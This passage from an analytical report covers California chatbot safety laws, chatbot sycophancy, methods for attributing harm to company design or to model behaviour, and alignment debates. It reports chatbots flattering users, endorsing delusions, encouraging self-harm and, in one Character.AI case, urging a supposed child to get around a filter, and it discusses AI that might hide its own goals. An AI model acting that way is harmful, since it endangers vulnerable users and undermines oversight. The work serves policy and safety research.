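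Operators must keep audit documents while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. If they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, they must preserve the relevant records for at least three years. The law doesn't require them to keep the model. If the model is no longer available, an expert with a complete transcript can't test what caused the replies. Outsiders already have this problem with the withdrawn versions of GPT-4o.

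### From "sycophantic" to "excessive praise"

The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Because the definition included "effect", a prosecutor would not have had to prove a motive, but might still have had to show that the flattery increased use. The definition would have been hard to apply to flattery that embarrassed users and drove them away.

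Industry groups called the term pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked for a list of specific, identifiable conduct instead. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the Assembly amended the bill twice in August. The final version bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and does not mention engagement. It also adds rules on romantic interest, emotional reliance and claims of a special understanding of the child.

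The new wording makes the cause less important, but the rule on flattery may not cover a chatbot that agrees with a false belief without praising the user. For example, a 15-year-old might say that his neighbours are signalling to him through their lights, and the chatbot might calmly agree. The operator might still be responsible under its general duty to reduce foreseeable risks of severe psychological harm. But the law defines such harm by its effect on "a reasonable child", which could exclude harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer.

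The 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes two explanations of sycophancy. Committee staff attribute it to training on human feedback, in which developers inadvertently favour replies that validate users. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, calls it "a curated design choice". Legislators could pass the final text without deciding which explanation was right.

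### Free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2025 that SB 243's rewards clause restricted speech based on its content. If so, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting them for all users, especially adults.

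SB 1119 partly meets that objection because an operator can apply its restrictions only to children. Its time limits may also be easier to defend than its rule on flattery, because checking whether a conversation lasted more than an hour doesn't require reading it. But limiting a law to children does not guarantee that it will survive a court challenge. In its April 2025 analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that courts had blocked California's laws on addictive feeds and age-appropriate design while litigation continued.

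The Assembly committee's staff gave a broader answer in 2026. They cited Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a case about social media moderation. She suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system's output becomes less connected to a person's choices. The staff concluded that, until a court rules otherwise, a state may restrict AI that is "operating on its own".

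On that reasoning, the cause of a harmful reply affects how strongly the Constitution protects it. Alder's managers chose to make their chatbot flatter people, so Alder has some claim that the flattery is its own expression. Birch has a weaker claim, because its chatbot did what the company had forbidden. A company that defends a reply as its own speech therefore makes it harder for itself to argue that the reply was an accident. Character.AI's argument in the Garcia case avoids this difficulty because it relies on users' right to receive speech, which may cover words that no one at the company chose.

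### Scope and cost

Industry groups also objected that both laws cover general assistants. TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a user's "social needs", and argued that rules for companion chatbots may not suit a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in 2025 that people also form intense attachments to general assistants, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. The cases against OpenAI support covering general assistants. Still, a two-hour limit makes more sense for a conversation about loneliness than for a chemistry project, and a student whose parents never link an account can't have the limit lifted.

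The industry coalition also called the rule against discouraging breaks unclear. A tutor that suggests finishing one more problem before stopping is very different from a companion that says it will suffer if the child leaves, so a company could reasonably ask for guidance on the distinction. The complaint that flattery is too subjective to regulate is less convincing from companies that already measure it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

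TechNet argued that outside audits are expensive, expose sensitive information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. The committee replied that companies should not be "grading their own homework". The case of GPT-4o supports the committee up to a point, since OpenAI's internal process did not include a sycophancy test before the April 2025 update, but an auditor would have helped only if it had asked for such a test. Legislators also reduced the cost of the audits by requiring them every two years instead of every year and exempting smaller companies.

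Another objection was that someone could sue under SB 243 over a glitch that skipped a reminder, though they would still have to show an injury. SB 1119 is narrower on this point because it lets children recover only for actual harm, and its final text omits the punitive damages that were in the June draft.

### Training targets and staff incentives

Neither law expressly prohibits a company from rewarding engagement in training or from choosing the version of a model that brings the most users back. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to go further by separating decisions about revenue from decisions about model safety, and by judging staff and leaders on safety results as well as growth. Under such a policy, OpenAI could have kept its target for daily users, but the people responsible for meeting it could not have decided whether a model was safe to release.

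The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported SB 1119, also asked legislators to ban unpredictable rewards, much as the first draft of SB 243 had, and to stop companies from training models on children's conversations. The final text of SB 1119 has no express ban on either. It restricts targeted ads for children but allows age-appropriate ads related to interests the child has expressed during the session, so companies can still earn money from a child's visit.

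One provision could still affect training, because it lets an operator use children's personal information only for certain purposes, such as providing the service, protecting safety or complying with the law. Using a child's messages to teach a model how to prolong conversations seems to fall outside those purposes. A company might argue that improving the model is part of maintaining the service, and if a court agreed, the company could continue to use children's messages this way.

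## How to tell company design from unintended model behaviour

California can require a company to guard against chatbot flattery without knowing its cause. But an engineer trying to stop the flattery needs to know the cause, and so does a jury deciding whether the company chose to have its chatbot flatter users. Researchers have begun to classify the causes of AI incidents, although *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

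### How incident researchers assign causes

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near misses, mostly drawn from news articles. One of its classification schemes labels 416 incidents intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 "other". An outcome counts as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal. That definition fits Alder, whose managers wanted a flattering chatbot and got one. It is harder to apply to Cedar, where a researcher expected the flattery but nobody wanted it, so an editor could defend either label.

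Editors rarely have enough evidence to be sure whether company design or unintended model behaviour caused a harm. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, and their scheme marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy from 202 privacy and ethical incidents in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, which also covers who was responsible.

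Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They look for an incident's causes in the system (its training, system prompt and surrounding software), in the context (the user's request, web pages and tools) and in the model's errors, such as overlooking part of a request. One aviation scheme they cite also has a level for organisational influences, but their framework has no separate category for these, so an investigator could complete it without asking why a company chose a particular reward.

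Sources disagree about whether GPT-4o's April 2025 update reflected company design or unintended model behaviour. Ezell and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's postmortem, treat it as a system failure whose cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Georgetown Law uses the same postmortem to conclude that OpenAI was "optimizing for immediate gratification over potentially harmful outcomes". The postmortem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the weakened reward signal that OpenAI described could have been a deliberate trade-off or a mistake.

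Six tests can help to tell company design from unintended model behaviour. Documents, published rules and the company's response to a problem are evidence of what its staff wanted. Removing the prompt, removing a reward and comparing the model with other companies' models help to locate the source of the behaviour.

### Evidence of what the company wanted

The most direct evidence of company design is a document in which staff state their aim. Its value depends on whether anyone acted on that aim. A strategy paper shows what staff wanted, but a guide instructing raters to reward replies for prolonging a chat would also show how the company trained the model to do it. A lack of such documents proves little, because employees who expect lawsuits may be careful about what they write down. An aim such as more return visits is also ambiguous, since a company can pursue it by making a better product.

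If a reply breaks the developer's published rules, it is probably not what the developer wanted. This test can mislead when a company publishes one rule and rewards the opposite in training. It also favours companies that publish nothing. Critics can check ChatGPT's replies against OpenAI's long Model Spec, but they can't do the same for a companion app with no published rules.

How a company responds to a known problem shows what it is willing to accept. But a quick fix may be a reaction to bad publicity, and a slow one may mean that the problem is hard. It is also often unclear when the company learned of the problem. The company may have stayed ignorant by not looking, or its monitoring may have missed the problem. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite.

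### Evidence of where the behaviour comes from

An investigator can send the same user messages to a model with and without the operator's system prompt or the character's description. If the harmful replies continue without it, the prompt isn't necessary for them. The company may still be responsible, because a developer can train a persona into the model, as Alder did. If the harmful replies stop, the prompt was necessary, but the model may have been necessary too. Ezell and colleagues describe a case from May 2025 in which an altered system prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The instruction explains the subject but doesn't fully explain why Grok raised it with people who had asked about something else.

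The test also has to start from the first message. If the investigator removes the prompt halfway through a conversation, the model can still imitate its earlier replies, which it wrote with the prompt in place.

Comparing developers with different sources of income can show whether a behaviour requires a commercial motive. The sycophancy in models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI suggests that sycophancy does not. However, developers share methods and training text, and some train their models on example replies written by other companies' chatbots. A behaviour that began because one company wanted engagement could therefore spread to a nonprofit's models. Even if a behaviour is common, one company may have deliberately made it worse.

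The best way to test whether a training target contributes to harm is to train the same model twice, with and without the reward signal for that target, and count the harmful replies from each version. If the harmful replies disappear without the signal, it was part of the cause. The test doesn't show why the company added the signal, which may have been harmless until another change weakened whatever was counteracting it. Withdrawing an update can't replace this test because it reverses every change at once.

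### When the prompt and the training interact

Suppose an operator uses a system prompt to tell a chatbot to keep people engaged, and the chatbot's model was trained on users' approval. Testers try every combination of prompt and model and count harmful replies per 1,000 conversations.

| | Ordinary model | Approval-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2 | 10 |
| Engagement-seeking prompt | 6 | 50 |

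The chatbot gives 50 harmful replies when both causes are present, 48 more than when neither is. Removing the prompt prevents 40 of the 50, and removing the approval training prevents 44. If each cause is responsible for the replies its removal prevents, the prompt accounts for 83% of the 48 extra replies and the training for 92%, which adds up to 175%.

The total is above 100% because some replies count twice. The prompt alone adds 4 harmful replies and the training alone adds 8. The remaining 36 appear only when the two are combined, so removing either one prevents all of them. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* explains the same problem in epidemiology, where several exposures can contribute to a disease.

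The counts don't determine how to divide the 36 between the training and the prompt. If the developer trained the model first and the operator then added the prompt, one could say that the training caused 8 and the prompt 40. The opposite order would produce the same chatbot, but one could then say that the prompt caused 4 and the training 44.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, propose a rule for such cases. If only one factor made a difference to an outcome, it gets all the responsibility. If the outcome needed both, or either would have been enough, they share it equally. For a smoker with lung cancer who had also been exposed to asbestos, the rule assigns about 52% to smoking and 46% to asbestos, and the rest to background risk. In the chatbot example it gives:

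- Prompt: (50 + 6 − 10 − 2) / 2 = 22
- Training: (50 + 10 − 6 − 2) / 2 = 26

These add up to 48, and each is the average of that cause's shares in the two orders above. The equal split is a choice about fairness, and others may choose differently. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 UK Supreme Court case, *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which exposure to asbestos at work had raised the risk of disease by only about 18% above the risk from background exposure. The court still assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work.

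The method also gives a result that doesn't depend on the equal split. If neither the prompt nor the training ever prevents a harmful reply, and each conversation contains at most one such reply, then between 36 and 40 of the 50 replies needed both causes and can't be attributed to either alone. The first assumption may be wrong for some conversations, since an engagement-seeking prompt could occasionally turn a dangerous exchange into a harmless story.

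Deciding what to change is much easier. Changing the prompt leaves 10 harmful replies, changing the model leaves 6, and changing both leaves 2. The operator can change the prompt today, while retraining the model takes longer.

The counts of 22 and 26 would be the same whether the developer trained on approval to increase revenue or because it sincerely thought approval was a good sign of helpfulness. They therefore do not distinguish company incentive misalignment from model misalignment.

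An investigator who removed only the prompt would see an 80% drop and might blame the operator. Another who replaced only the model would see an 88% drop and might blame the developer. To discover that the prompt and model interact, they need to test all four combinations of the two, with enough conversations in each. About 280 conversations per version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50 and 10 per 1,000 at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting the difference between 10 and 6 takes almost 7,800 per version, which is easy for a company with millions of users but expensive for outsiders who need people to judge the replies.

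### The tests applied to the cases

In the table, "missing" means there is no public evidence good enough to use. The entries on Character.AI and Adam Raine rest partly on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Documented aim | Breach of own rules | Without prompt or persona | Other companies' models | Without the reward | Response once it knew | Best reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
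| Chai, 2023 | Longer chats and return visits | Missing | Missing | Manipulative farewells on several apps | Shorter chats; harm not counted | Added moderation, kept retention as a goal | Company chose engagement; source of harmful replies unknown |
| Meta's Billie | Romance permitted; anonymous reports of pressure for engagement | Flirting allowed; no rule found on claiming to be real | Missing | Character.AI's characters also claimed to be real | Missing | Removed passages on children, kept adult romance | Company accepted flirting; invitations unexplained |
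| xAI's Ani | Jealousy, if the copied prompt is authentic | Missing | Missing | Similar clinging on other apps | Missing | Missing | Company design; commercial motive plausible |
| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Engaging tone, not extremism | Yes, by xAI's account | Stopped without three lines, by xAI's account | Missing | Missing | Took it offline, changed the prompt | Foreseeable side effect of prompt and model together |
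| Character.AI | Growth, as alleged; internal records missing | Probably, since filters blocked some replies | Harm also from innocuous characters | Meta's characters also claimed to be real | Missing | Ended open-ended chat for minors | Model or its training in many replies; motive unknown |
| April 2025 update | Return visits, but not flattery | Yes | Missing | Flattery common across developers | Missing | Withdrew it, restored another sycophantic version | Foreseen side effect, possibly accepted |
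| Restored GPT-4o | Usage would decide how long it stayed | Yes | Delusions still endorsed in a test | Results vary widely | Missing | Resold it with known faults, rerouted sensitive chats | Misaligned model whose faults the company accepted |
| Raine | Staying in the conversation; purpose disputed | Yes, if the quotations are accurate | Missing | An open Meta model also drifted | Missing | Missing for the months before his death | Probably model misalignment, with heavy reliance on a weak safeguard |

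Chai would look much like Alder if we judged it only by its stated aim. But while there is strong evidence that Chai wanted engagement, the evidence that this caused the harm is weak because its tests of the reward model did not count harmful replies.

When xAI removed three lines from Grok's prompt, suspicion shifted from the model to xAI's instructions. This was like showing that the count falls from 50 to 10 in the invented example, but it didn't show what a different model would have done with the same lines.

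In Character.AI's case, the replies from innocuous characters matter most, because without them the company could plausibly blame most of the harm on users who wrote suggestive characters.

The evidence on the restored GPT-4o comes closest to a clear answer. When Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o without ChatGPT's system prompt, it still often endorsed delusions, which suggests that the tendency was in the model. But it was continuing conversations that had begun with a prompt in place, and the version tested may not have been the one OpenAI restored.

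OpenAI then chose to sell the model again, which added a company decision to the model's fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in June 2025, two months before the restoration, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave an internal presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, so staff plainly knew about the general danger by then.

In the Raine case, the most important unknown is what OpenAI knew before Adam died. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Yet the family's lawyers say its moderation software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. Both accounts can be true if the software recorded scores that nobody had the job of reading. If so, OpenAI did not knowingly accept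 the danger to Adam, but it had the means to discover it.

### What outsiders cannot see

Almost the whole reward column is missing because only developers can test whether a harmful reply would have scored well in training. Outsiders don't know the reward signals or their weights. They also lack the training data, which would show whether example replies flattered people and whether training included any long conversations with someone in distress.

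Launch metrics are almost as hard to obtain. Even the number of people who still used GPT-4o each day before its retirement is uncertain. Fortune (2026) put it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily ChatGPT users, but ChatGPT's weekly total would imply about 800,000. If outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, they are unlikely to find out how many of those people were in distress.

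Families often have a transcript, which is valuable but doesn't include the system prompt, the safety software's scores or the other replies the chatbot might have given. Companies may also delete some of these records quickly. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a policy violation. The Raines sued 137 days after their son died. By then, a company with a 30-day limit and no reason to flag the conversation could have deleted its own copy.

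### The disclosures that would help most

The most useful requirement would be for developers to keep a working copy of each model involved in a serious incident, along with its prompts and settings, and let independent investigators test it. The investigators could then run the prompt test themselves and replay a transcript with different amounts of earlier conversation. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the developer's premises, which would protect trade secrets better than publication. Investigators should also be able to score the harmful replies with the reward signals from that time, which takes much less computation than retraining the model.

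To learn what managers knew, investigators need the record of the launch decision as well as the saved model. This record should include the measures managers saw, the warnings staff gave, any rejected safeguards and the name of whoever approved the release. Sidhu and colleagues likewise recommend preserving design changes, documented safeguards and approval routes along with technical logs. A regulator that could demand only two things should probably ask for the saved model and this record, since together they cover the source of the behaviour and the company's reasons.

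Next, companies should publish a log of changes to each version. Ezell and colleagues want it to cover training data, feedback, learning methods and the surrounding software. Researchers could use the log to decide which experiments are worth running, but it wouldn't separate the effects of changes released together, as often happens and did in April 2025. Companies should therefore also publish harm counts with and without any new reward based on users' approval. These counts would be most informative if reported separately for the heaviest users and for people in distress.

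Disclosing everything to the public would be a mistake, because conversations about suicide and delusion are among the most private records a company holds, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data. An investigator with access to the records could publish the results without the conversations.

The timing of a study also matters. According to MLex (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency limited its chatbot study to a small number of companies because he did not want to describe an industry that had since changed. A late study also can't test models that no longer exist.

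Incident-reporting laws could provide some of this evidence, but their coverage varies. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so it could cover a case like Adam's. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mainly covers catastrophic risk, stolen models, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, so a death after months of conversation with a chatbot would not clearly qualify.

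Reporting forms matter as much as the definitions. On the European Commission's template, a company answers "What went wrong with the system?" and gives the likely cause, leaving firm conclusions to a later report. It could truthfully answer that its safeguards weakened in a long conversation without explaining why it had not tested them in long conversations. A better form would also include questions about who knew of the weakness, when they learned of it, and what the company decided to do.

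## Whether these cases are evidence about AI alignment

Even with the saved model and the launch record, people could still disagree about whether a harmful reply was an alignment failure, because they disagree about what the model should have been aligned with. Some papers skip that question. *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) attributes several reported suicides, in passing, to missing or faulty alignment. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the failure in Adam Raine's case "was traced directly" to contradictions in OpenAI's rules. His family's lawyers allege this, but no court has found it.

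### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever creates and runs it, regardless of the harm to others. They call it socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is greatly increasing political polarisation but leaves it running. The system did what Mark asked, so they count this as a failure of social alignment only.

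Alder is in Mark's position. The table compares Alder's and Birch's chatbots against four standards. Both chatbots gave the same flattering answer to a man who thought his neighbours were signalling to him.

| Aligned with | Alder, which ordered flattery | Birch, which forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's intentions | Yes | No |
| What the user wants to hear | Yes | Yes |
| The user's interests | No | No |
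| Society's interests | No, since his sister and neighbours may suffer too | No, for the same reason |

The two companies differ only in what they intended. Whether a deliberately engaging companion counts as aligned also depends on who is using it. An adult who pays for Ani's jealousy as interactive melodrama may be getting what xAI intended and what he wants, without being harmed. If a lonely subscriber stops seeing his friends because of Ani, the companion is still aligned with xAI's presumed intentions but no longer with his interests.

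*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) concludes that, for complex systems, it is incoherent to call a model "aligned" without specifying for whom. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling) argues that human intentions are an incomplete standard when an AI system affects several parties, and that "helpful, honest and harmless" is incomplete too.

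They are probably right about how a model ought to behave. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product should look at its effects on users and society. But someone who wants to know whether training methods work has to start from what the developer was trying to achieve, and by that standard Alder's training succeeded.

### The argument from unintended behaviour

The case for treating these harms as evidence about alignment has three premises and a conclusion:

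1. The developer did not want the behaviour.
2. Training produced it.
3. It survived the developer's attempts to correct it.
4. So present methods do not reliably give models the dispositions their developers intend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025 as online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of human extinction from AI. They focus there less on the harm itself than on what it shows about AI companies' control over their models. Miller (2026), who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, applies similar reasoning to Sewell Setzer's death in *The Story of AI Might Be This*. Miller writes that "this isn't just negligence", because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people want.

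### Did developers want it?

The first premise is false for the flirting that Meta's standards allowed and, if the copied prompt is authentic, for Ani. It is well supported for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which broke OpenAI's own rules, and for the Character.AI character that tried to persuade a supposed child to get around the company's filter.

A critic could object that a company's conduct matters more than its rules. If a company rewards approval, sees return visits rise and releases the model anyway, it has shown that it wanted flattery, or at least did not mind it. Miller replies that companies have had every incentive to stop their products from harming users, including lawsuits, damage to their reputations and scrutiny from regulators.

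That reply is convincing for a message that encourages suicide, which no company could expect to profit from, but much less so for everyday flattery, which rarely leads to a lawsuit and may bring users back to the chatbot. Miller also writes that nobody at Character.AI wanted Setzer to die, which is surely true. But the premise requires that nobody wanted the chatbot's replies, and the company may have been content for its characters to be romantic without having thought about a 14-year-old using them.

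### Did training produce it?

OpenAI blamed the April flattery on training, but the system prompt may have contributed, so one could argue that the model was only following instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the 25 April version, which told GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". By 28 April OpenAI had replaced this with an instruction to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

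However, matching someone's tone doesn't require agreeing with him. A friend can be as chatty as the man with the signalling neighbours and still tell him that the lights mean nothing. A model that responded to the instruction by agreeing with users did more than the instruction required. GPT-4o also endorsed delusions when Moore and colleagues tested it without ChatGPT's prompt, so the prompt probably made an existing tendency worse.

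Yudkowsky and Soares explain the tendency with the principle that "you don't get what you train for". OpenAI's account of what happened in April suggests a simpler explanation, that the training worked but its target, users' approval, was badly chosen. The case is still evidence that developers may not get what they intend, but it is weak evidence that models fail to learn the targets they are given.

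Other critics doubt that chatbots caused the harm. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that clinicians often cannot predict a suicide even among their own patients, so nobody should be confident that a chatbot caused one. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the term "AI psychosis" lumps together conditions that psychiatrists usually keep apart. It also objects to "AI-induced psychosis" because that term adds a claim about the cause.

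These are good reasons for caution in court. But the alignment argument depends on what the chatbot wrote, not on what happened to the person afterwards, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. They also claim that chatbots have caused psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, citing news stories about people with no history of mental illness. Such stories can't establish this, because many people would become psychotic while using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves estimate that about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point and that ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users. That implies about 6 million users with an episode in their lifetime, or about 100,000 a year if the episodes were spread over sixty years.

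### Did it survive correction?

By August 2025 OpenAI had changed the prompt, withdrawn the April update and released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares still cited examples of flattery from August, and most of the news stories they collected described events well after the April fixes. They concluded that OpenAI's sustained efforts, made under public embarrassment, had not been enough.

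The efforts were less sustained than that implies. OpenAI kept the March version of GPT-4o although Altman had called it too sycophantic, and in August it put GPT-4o back on sale. If a fault persists because a company keeps selling the faulty product, that is poor evidence that the company can't fix the fault. OpenAI may not have used its best methods on GPT-4o either. One of these methods is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* had the impression that OpenAI had applied it only to its separate reasoning models. OpenAI could easily confirm or deny the commenter's claim.

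Later results are a bigger problem for the premise. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. Yudkowsky and Soares had already written that they would not be surprised if companies mostly solved the problem, but that the fixes would suppress a visible symptom without addressing its source.

This makes their theory hard to test, since it is consistent with both a fault that persists and a fault that disappears. A fairer test is whether a correction also works in situations the developer did not train for. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm less often when the test included more of the earlier conversation, and in real use it encouraged emotional reliance more often than GPT-5.2 had. OpenAI has corrected specific faults in its models, but usually after people complained, and with little assurance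 that related faults would also disappear.

The conclusion therefore holds for the methods companies were using in 2025, if "reliably" means without months of fixes after release. The conclusion would be false if it meant that developers cannot instil what they intend even when they try hard.

### Product negligence as a rival explanation

Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, who was a technical expert in the Raine and Garcia cases, thinks the companies could have prevented the harm with tools they already had. Carlton (2025) lists several in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*: limiting use, turning off human-like features by default, and referring users to people who can help. Like the Raines' lawyers, she points out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. She thinks competition for market share explains why OpenAI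 "won't prioritize" such measures.

Others share her impatience with talk of unforeseen behaviour. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the industry, criticises OpenAI for writing about society "adapting" to chatbots as if they were a natural phenomenon rather than the result of the company's design choices. The technology writer Anil Dash also blames "the choices that the Big AI companies have made" in *How did we end up threatening our kids' lives with AI?* (2026). *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes chatbots as following social media, whose engagement-driven designs have already harmed young people.

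Carlton is most persuasive about limits on use, because a company can end a session after an hour without understanding its model. The comparison with copyright is less exact. Software can compare a reply with a known song, but it has to interpret a message to recognise despair. She also writes that ChatGPT does not redirect users in distress, which conflicts with the referrals that OpenAI later described in court.

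Keeping people in the chat isn't always the most profitable choice. In the comments on the LessWrong post *AI Induced Psychosis: A Shallow Investigation*, one commenter imagined ChatGPT introducing two users who live near each other and giving them a voucher for coffee, which might earn more than keeping them at home. The commenter conceded that the most profitable design might still be exploitative.

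The Raine case suggests that a company can be negligent and its model misaligned at the same time. OpenAI's alleged failure to automatically stop Adam's conversations doesn't explain why the model broke the ban on encouraging self-harm. Carlton's explanation can replace the alignment argument only where the company wanted the harmful replies themselves, as Alder did.

### Choosing the target as part of alignment

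A third group of writers would refuse to choose between these explanations. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a system perfectly aligned with its company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with other people's. They describe how a user's wish for connection loses its meaning when the software records it as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. Turley's target of 5% more daily users fits this description because it measured visits rather than what people came for. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) agrees that successful alignment would not guarantee safety for society.

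Lange gives the most precise account of how the two causes combine. He traces sycophancy both to training on human ratings, which encourages it under any business model, and to revenue that depends on attention. He argues that training on signals that track real benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute for those signals. Relying on them is at first a matter of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows the scores are misleading and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Training on retention or revenue puts the company in a conflict of interest from the start.

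Under this scheme, the thumbs-up reward of April 2025 was a failure of competence, unless documents show that OpenAI knew what the reward would do. Using return visits to choose the winning version was a conflict of interest, even if nobody wanted the model to flatter users. Lange adds that correcting the model's behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the same company will make the next decision with the same interests. His complaint therefore still applies even though GPT-5.4 gives better replies.

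His claim that training on ratings encourages sycophancy regardless of revenue may understate the role of business. In describing an objection to its own position, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) notes that companies adopt such training because commercial products have to respond to what users expect. But nonprofit developers also train on ratings, so commerce can't be the only reason.

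Korinek and Balwit describe alignment as identifying one's goals, conveying them to the AI system and getting the system to act on them. A company that sincerely wants honest advice but rewards its model for thumbs-up ratings has failed to convey its goal, so almost anyone would call this an alignment failure. The disagreement is only about a company that picks a harmful target because it is profitable. If that also counts as misalignment, the company can't excuse itself by saying its model worked as intended. But Alder and Birch then fall into the same category, although Alder's engineers had control over their model and Birch's did not. Korinek and Balwit avoid that confusion by using separate terms for direct and social alignment.

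### Models that can explain what they are doing wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that chatbots which encourage delusions can explain why this is wrong. They imagine a man, John, who agrees that flattering a friend on the verge of psychosis would make the friend worse, and then flatters him anyway. They would not trust John with power, however well he treated everyone else. If a model behaves like John, more knowledge won't help, because it already knows the behavior is harmful but isn't disposed to act on that knowledge.

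They also cite the case of Allan Brooks, whose delusion one chatbot had encouraged. He recovered partly by describing it to a second chatbot, which had not seen the earlier conversation and quickly identified the claims as baseless. New York Times reporters then found that the second chatbot could also encourage delusions.

But a model can produce both kinds of reply without holding a belief and ignoring it. Training makes certain replies more likely after certain texts. A question about whether it is wrong to encourage a delusion resembles an exam question, and training has rewarded the textbook answer. Three weeks of excited messages about a secret discovery resemble a chat between friends or a novel, and there training has rewarded replies that suit the mood. The April prompt about matching the user's vibe would have made such replies even more likely. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral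 failures in Large Language Models* makes a related point about models that rate themselves as careful and kind. Those ratings come from the same training as the flattery.

This weakens the comparison with John, because we assume that his stated opinion and his behaviour come from one settled character. It doesn't help the developer, who wanted the model to follow its textbook answer in long conversations too. Because a model's answers can differ from its behaviour, asking it about its values is a poor way to test them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) therefore examines how models behave in situations that strain their values. It cites Setzer's death among its reasons for better testing.

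Researchers could study the gap between recognising a delusion and responding to it by stopping a conversation just before a harmful reply and asking the model whether the user seems deluded. If it says yes but still encourages him when the original conversation resumes, it could recognise the delusion, but this did not change its reply. If it says no, the conversation had impaired its judgement as well as its reply. Because the question itself hints at a delusion, researchers would also need to check the model's internal activity for signs of recognition when the question is not asked.

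### Faulty rewards and aims of a model's own

The best-supported conclusions are modest. One is that a reward can be a poor measure of what a developer wants. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training. The gap can be small in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, but nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula. Helping a distressed person is similarly hard to specify, and users' approval turned out to be a poor proxy for it.

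The usual tests can also miss the result. In *AI Craziness Notes*, Zvi discusses Spiral-Bench, which measures sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions in simulated 20-turn chats. He notes that the worst problems seem to appear consistently in chats with many turns.

Some researchers fear something much worse than a faulty reward, namely that a future AI system might pursue a long-term objective of its own and hide it until people can no longer interfere (*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, 2026). The chatbot cases hardly support this fear. GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users complained about it almost at once. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that ChatGPT does not seem strategic, since it doesn't persuade deluded hedge fund managers to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

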